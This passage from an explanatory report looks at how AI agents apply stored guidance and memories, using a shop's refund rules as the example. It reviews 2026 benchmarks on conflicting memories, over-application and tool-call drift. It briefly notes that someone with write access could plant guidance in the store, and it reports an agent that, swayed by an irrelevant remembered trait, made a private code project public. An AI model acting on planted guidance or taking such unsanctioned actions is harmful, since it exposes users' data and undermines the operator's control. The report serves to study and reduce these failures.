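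None of these studies tested expiry dates. A review date should still help, because it gives someone a reason to look at an old item that people have stopped questioning. Automatic expiry would suit a temporary offer but could be dangerous for a safety rule. If item 4 expired, the agent might start paying refunds of any size, so the rule should stay in force until its owner has reviewed it.

Software can do some of the checking. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that hosts flag any file path in an instruction that no longer exists, although they haven't tested this. Every night, the shop could compare the number in item 4 with the limit in its refund system and send any difference to the owner, without assuming which is right.

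The shop also needs to control who can change the guidance store, because anyone who can write to it can plant guidance that the agent will treat as the shop's own. For example, the agent could propose new items from its experience but wait for staff to approve them. For deletions, Chakrabarti recommends that a person approve them and that automatic pruning leave safety rules alone, since a program working from recorded reasons will sometimes delete a rule that is still needed.

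## What happens when items conflict or are applied where they do not belong?

Two items in a store can call for different actions in the same conversation, even when both are up to date. If a 600-euro coffee machine arrives smashed, then under item 4 the refund goes to a human, whether the limit is 200 or 500 euros. Item 5 records that an earlier customer with a damaged parcel got her money back and kept the goods, and an agent could take this as permission to refund the coffee machine at once. The shop can settle this conflict in advance by deciding which item takes priority. For other conflicts, the store contains no answer, so the agent has to find out more.

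### Conflicts that a stated order can settle

Parlant lets staff define relations between rules, which the software applies after a model has decided which rules match the conversation:

- Priority: when two rules match, one takes precedence. If an enterprise customer asks about pricing, the rule to quote enterprise prices beats the rule to quote standard ones.
- Suppression: a match on one rule stops another from matching. Once a customer has declined an upsell, a rule about good opportunities for an upsell drops out.
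- Entailment: a match on one rule brings in another without a separate check. A VIP member, for example, also counts as having loyalty status.

For the coffee machine, the shop could give item 4 priority over item 5. Parlant would then demote or exclude item 5, depending on the configuration. Demotion works better here, because the agent can hand the customer over and tell its colleague about the earlier case. If Parlant excluded item 5, the agent might tell the customer to post back broken glass. With entailment, a match on item 5 could also bring in item 1, since the agent needs an order number for any refund.

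Priority takes effect only when both items match. Before the order lookup, the agent might receive only item 5 and promise a refund that item 4 would have stopped. The shop could prevent this by adding a price limit to item 5. Staff also have to spot each conflict before they can rank the items, and 1,000 items form 499,500 pairs that could conflict.

The host could instead deliver both items and state their ranks in the prompt, but models don't follow stated ranks reliably. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) found that Qwen models followed stated ranks more often with reasoning turned on. On tasks with tools and files, all 26 model configurations followed a policy over a competing line less often when the policy came first in the system prompt than when the same words were in a user message. Moving the policy after the competing line made the Qwen 3 models follow it more often, but only 3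 of their 10 configurations did so most of the time. Having software remove the lower-ranked item before the call is therefore safer.

### Conflicts with no answer in the store

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* tests agents on instructions with mutually exclusive constraints, ranked to determine which one to obey. Real stores often have no such ranks. In an example from *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to deploy an application. The user's saved notes give one destination and a skill file requires another, and both sources are legitimate. The paper's benchmark has 52 such scenarios and records which source the agent follows.

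In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask what an agent should do when it can't justify following either side of a conflict. Their benchmark, TANGLE, has 541 cases about 40 invented people. Each case gives the model 8 to 11 memories that together contain a conflict, six more on related subjects, and an ordinary request that omits the information needed to resolve the conflict. Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, score each response from 0 to 4 on five abilities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the memories. The table shows average totals for five models.

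| Kind of conflict | Example | Cases | Average out of 20 (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on context | The best way to reach a colleague depends on his current work | 193 | 14.8, 15.0 |
| Sources disagree | A written insurance policy and a verbal exception to it | 227 | 11.9, 11.6 |
| A habit keeps changing | A sleep schedule that the user adopts, drops and tries again | 121 | 10.8, 10.1 |

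Every model was weakest at asking for clarification. When the user's habits changed, the models scored about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness but only 0.7 for clarification. They described the user's changes of mind accurately, then recommended a fixed plan as if the latest habit would last.

The scoring exaggerates this weakness somewhat. Yang and colleagues accept that several responses can be appropriate, yet a model that gives good advice for each possible situation still loses points if it asks no questions. This doesn't explain the confidence scores, which were also only 0.7 to 1.0 with changing habits.

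Fixed rules, such as always trusting the newest memory, the majority or a preferred source, don't solve the problem because they give a definite answer even when the evidence doesn't support one. In 28% of the context cases, the memories were tied, so the majority rule had no basis for choosing. A program that looked for opposing words found only 18% of the conflicts. The researchers' alternative has the model first choose among six actions (commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask, verify, wait, or try something reversible) and then write a response to match. This improved the match between confidence and evidence for all three models tested, but Gemini 3.1 Pro covered less of the relevant information, so its overall score barely changed.

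An agent can't notice a conflict if it receives only one side. When memory systems had to extract memories from conversations themselves, Letta preserved the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases and MemOS in 46.2%. A shop's agent can miss a conflict in the same way if the shop's search returns only the closest past judgment.

Suppose the shop's stored guidance also includes a judgment that required another customer to return her damaged goods, again with no reason given. Parlant's disambiguation rules can have the agent ask a customer what she means by "upgrade", but a customer can't explain why two managers decided differently. The agent should ask the staff, who can then record which judgment takes priority or what fact distinguishes the two cases.

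### Sound items in the wrong place

Over-application means following an item in a situation its author didn't intend it for. Under item 6, the agent keeps replies short for customers in a hurry. If one of them asks how to handle a leaking battery, a short reply could leave out a safety step. No other item contradicts item 6, so a priority rule wouldn't help.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with memories of a user's beliefs and preferences. In three of its five tasks, the model must limit a memory's influence because the question is factual, the request falls outside the memory's scope, or verified evidence conflicts with the memory. The other two test whether the model uses a valid memory and whether it picks the current version of one that has changed. In a typical scope case, a user who likes concise writing needs a detailed team report. The table gives two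 models' results on the scope task.

| What the model received | Qwen3-8B: correct | Followed the memory wrongly | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: correct | Followed the memory wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 70.0% | 24.7% | 79.0% | 17.0% |
| Memories from A-Mem | 53.1% | 35.0% | 83.0% | 15.0% |
| Memories from SuperMemory | 34.7% | 57.0% | 74.3% | 19.0% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 13.3% | 27.0% | 28.0% | 21.0% |

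SuperMemory more than doubled over-application with the smaller model. Mem0 had the lowest accuracy with both models, but it raised over-application only slightly, so most of its extra errors had some other cause. On factual questions, all seven memory systems made both models less accurate than with no memory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 74.3% to between 56.3% and 63.4%, depending on the system.

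With Qwen3-8B, 61 to 62% of the errors under Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory, so better search would fix fewer than half of them.

### Changes in reasoning

An irrelevant memory can also affect how a model reasons without making its answer obviously wrong. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose 422 questions, such as dilemmas about work and money, for which three annotators agreed that the asker's personal attributes shouldn't matter. A model answered each question with and without being told something about the user, such as her age or occupation. Another model labelled every reasoning step with the kind of value it was based on, such as preventing harm or personal feelings.

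The drift score is the number of mismatches between the two sequences of labels, aligned as closely as possible, divided by the length of the longer sequence. If the labels change from "protective, practical, practical" to "personal, practical, social", two of the three don't match, so the score is 0.67.

All ten kinds of attribute increased drift in all four models. The increases ranged from 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations and were usually among the largest for trans status and disability. Meaningless filler text did not significantly increase drift, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the effect. Drift doesn't necessarily make the reasoning worse, and Fang and colleagues describe the results as signals of risk.

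Training helped only partly. The best methods lowered the drift score from 0.242 to 0.204 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.309 to 0.186 for Gemma2-2B. Reinforcement learning also lowered the score for Phi-4-mini, but human raters found that irrelevant details distracted the model 15 percentage points more often. An operator who trains a model to reduce drift should therefore also have people read its answers.

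### Changes in tool calls

Over-application is more dangerous when the agent acts, because users rarely inspect the settings of a tool call. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers that its user skims novels. Before merging a large product catalogue, the agent therefore sets the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

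Their benchmark has 105 scenarios, each pairing a personal trait, such as impatience or thrift, with an unrelated professional task. The agent makes the call in each scenario with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that reveal the trait. The researchers count the share of critical settings that change for the worse compared with the call without memories. Across eight models, this share was 5 to 12% with neutral memories and 38 to 83% with memories that reveal the trait.

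These rates are worst cases, not estimates of how often drift happens in ordinary use, because Dabas and colleagues had a model revise each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. When they swapped in memories written for other scenarios, the effect shrank to 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

They also scanned 6,062 real tools from a public registry and flagged 608 with settings that seemed susceptible. In one example, a relaxed attitude to risk led the agent to make a private code project public, exposing code covered by health privacy law. The stress test produced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. If those rates held for all 6,062 tools, about 840 would be susceptible, more than a third of them unflagged. Three unflagged cases are too few for a precise estimate, however.

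The problem arose partly because memory systems often saved a preference as a general directive without its personal context, so the agent could no longer tell where the preference applied. The same could happen to item 6 if a program shortened it to "Keep replies short".

Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its rate of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, compared with 7% with neutral memories. A separate model that filtered memories for relevance removed every harmful one in the benchmark, where personal and professional matters were easy to tell apart. On 50 harder cases, it let through 10.3% of the irrelevant memories and kept only 61% of the relevant ones. Such cases require a filter to infer, for example, that a follower of the philosopher Peter Singer probably wants vegetarian meal plans.

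### Too much influence and too little

That last test measures two errors at once. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCalib*, do this for individual statements within a memory. Each statement has a target level for the current request: ignore it (0), let it give limited support (1), or let it control part of the answer (2). A judge model rates the level that the response actually shows. Over-use (O) is the total number of levels by which statements exceed their targets, under-use (U) is the total by which they fall short, and the response's score is:

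0.5^(O + U)

For the coffee machine, item 4 should control the reply and item 5 should only support it. If the agent refunds the money because of item 5 and ignores item 4, over-use is 1 and under-use is 2, so the score is 0.5³ = 0.125.

The test set has 1,500 requests about health, coding and general matters. The models answered with reasoning turned off.

| Model | Every statement at the right level | At least one over-used | At least one under-used |
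|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.4% | 53.3% | 35.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.0% | 68.7% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 12.2% | 80.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.3% | 50.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-8B after training with MemCalib-RL | 67.9% | 23.5% | 12.3% |

Most models over-used statements more often than they under-used them, but Qwen3-8B did the reverse. It would have ranked first among the untrained models here if only over-use had been measured, even though it under-used at least one statement in most of its responses.

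Ordinary training methods tended to reduce either over-use or under-use of memory while increasing the other, partly because they reward or penalise a whole response at once. Cao and colleagues' method, MemCalib-RL, uses a removal test to find the tokens responsible. For over-use, it deletes the over-used statements and puts most of the penalty on the tokens that then become less likely. For under-use, it targets tokens that the memory made less likely but the model wrote anyway. This reduced both errors in all three models they trained. The training and test examples came from the same process, but the trained models also did best on a separate benchmark of user preferences.

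### Learning when to use an item and when to avoid it

Operators who can't retrain their model can change the items instead. When an item does harm, its text may be wrong, or the agent may have used it where it doesn't apply. Rewriting a sound item because the agent misapplied it once could make it worse in the cases where it works.

Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, describe DiscernMem, which tries to distinguish these problems in teams of agents. Each rule has a list of conditions for using it and a list for avoiding it. After a task, the system works as follows:

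1. It reruns the task once with only that rule and once with no rules, and subtracts the second score from the first.
2. If the rule did harm outside its conditions, the system looks for a specific exception and adds it to the avoidance list. A rule for repairing code might not apply, for instance, when the fault is in the testing environment.
3. If the rule did harm within its conditions and a model finds a definite flaw, such as a missing step, the system edits the text. It accepts an edit only after testing it on this task and some earlier ones.
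4. If the cause remains unclear, it leaves the text alone.

Across four benchmarks, DiscernMem averaged 59.0, 56.9 and 59.7 in three multi-agent frameworks, compared with 58.3, 56.4 and 55.4 for the best rival in each. Agents without memory scored between 42 and 46. The conditions contributed little to these scores. When Hao and colleagues hid them and stopped using them in the search, which also removed the restriction of rules to particular agents, the score fell by 1.75 points on a planning test and 1.15 on a coding test. Skipping the tests of edited rules lowered the scores more, by 2.84 and 1.85 points.

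The avoidance list can only grow, and it overrides the conditions for use. Suppose the agent wrongly applied item 5 to the coffee machine, and the system recorded the exception as "electrical goods" instead of "expensive goods". The agent would then stop applying item 5 to a damaged 10-euro phone charger, and later successes wouldn't remove that exception. The researchers acknowledge this limit. The method also needs tasks that software can repeat and grade.

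### Separate lists for separate kinds of task

Another approach is to separate lessons from different kinds of work. *RIZZ* (Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026) divides the store into branches. A model labels each request by function and subject, such as completing code for a particular library, and the system sends it to a matching branch or creates a new one. Each branch has its own examples, rules and record of mistakes, and only results that pass an automatic check can add to its examples.

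With Claude Haiku 4.5, RIZZ beat the same model without memory on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | No memory | RIZZ |
|---|---|---|
| StreamBench (mixed tasks in sequence) | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| TRACE (different kinds of task, learned in turn) | 0.637 | 0.706 |
| LongMemEval-S (recall of past conversations) | 0.202 | 0.484 |
| τ-Bench (customer service with tools) | 0.352 | 0.400 |

Most of this gain probably comes from something other than the separation. In a smaller test on TRACE with GPT-4o mini, forcing everything into one branch lowered the score from 0.505 to 0.485, while leaving out the verified memories lowered it to 0.439. The separation is also only partial, because the system keeps mistakes within their own branch but can retrieve successful examples and rules from other branches.

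Splitting a store too finely can leave each part with too few examples. On DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems, RIZZ spread requests across about forty branches, most with fewer than ten examples. It was the only StreamBench task on which RIZZ did worse than a system with no memory, and merging the small branches by programming library didn't help. The shop could reasonably separate refunds from product advice, but item 6 should stay outside both lists because customers in a hurry ask about both.

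### Permission to deliver nothing

A system can also deliver nothing when no item is good enough. In *CAVE-Mem* (2026), this is a normal outcome whenever an experience is relevant but its conditions aren't met, and the agent then answers as it would have without that experience. Vahdat and Vaezipoor found that supplying corrections that don't apply can turn an agent that is always right into one that is always wrong.

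*Learning When to Remember* (2026) states when delivering nothing has the higher expected reward:

γp_f + δp_r + κp_c > αp_v + βp_a

The right side of the formula contains the chances that a delivered memory proves useful in a check (p_v) or that the agent accepts it (p_a). The left side contains the chances that the memory is a false match (p_f), that the agent rejects it (p_r), or that silence would have been correct (p_c). The Greek letters are weights that the operator chooses. Suppose a false match has a weight of 2, a verified success 1 and the other outcomes 0.5. With p_v = 0.5, p_a = 0.1, p_f = 0.2, p_r = 0.2 and p_c = 0.3, the left side is 0.65 and the right side 0.55. The left side is larger, so the system should stay silent, even though the memory would prove useful half the time. The formula has no separate penalty for staying silent when the agent needed the item, so a shop would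 have to add one for item 4.

Experiments so far provide little evidence that withholding guidance helps by itself. In the Meta experiment described earlier, Wu and colleagues found almost no difference in completed tasks between a memory agent that could stay silent and one that couldn't. *REM* holds back the record of a related past repair until one of the coding agent's tests fails, then shows it for a single turn. The agent solved 27.6% of tasks with *REM* and 24.9% without memory. That difference is eight successes in 297 attempts, which could be chance. The agent also read a document drawn from past experience at the start of every run, so any real gain may not have come from holding back the record.

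### The cost of narrow conditions

All these remedies restrict when an item applies, which prevents some misuse but can also stop the agent from using the item where its author would have wanted. Xiang and colleagues measured both effects by telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories only when appropriate. With the full conversation in the prompt, its accuracy rose by 31.6 points when memory conflicted with evidence. But accuracy on requests that called for a valid memory fell by 13 to 21 points, depending on the memory system. Asking "Are you sure?" was worse, with average losses of 10 to 28 points.

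Whether it is worse to leave an item out when it applies or to deliver it when it doesn't depends on the item. Suppose item 4 applies in 50 of every 1,000 conversations, and the shop uses a filter with the error rates Dabas and colleagues found in their harder cases. The filter would leave the item out of about 20 of those 50 conversations, so the agent might pay 20 large refunds that a person should have checked. It would also deliver the item in about 98 of the other 950, where it would usually do no harm because its wording limits it to large refunds. Item 4 should therefore have a broad delivery condition. Item 5 should have a narrow one because its text states no limits and misuse could cost the shop the price of a coffee machine.

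Few studies would help an operator find this balance, because most don't measure both errors separately.

| Study | Measures use where an item doesn't belong | Measures failure to use an item that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues (MemCalib) | Yes | Yes, in the same responses |
| Xiang and colleagues (MemSyco-Bench) | Yes | Yes, in separate tasks |
| Dabas and colleagues (tool drift) | Yes | Only in the test of the relevance filter |
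| Fang and colleagues (DriftLens) | Yes | No |
| Hao and colleagues (DiscernMem) | Only through overall scores | Only through overall scores |
| Goel and colleagues (RIZZ) | Only through overall scores | Only through overall scores |

A shop can measure both errors by writing pairs of test conversations that differ in one important fact. For item 5, one customer's lamp breaks in the post and the other customer drops hers at home. The manager who made the original decision should also judge some borderline cases, such as a lamp that arrives intact in a crushed gift box.
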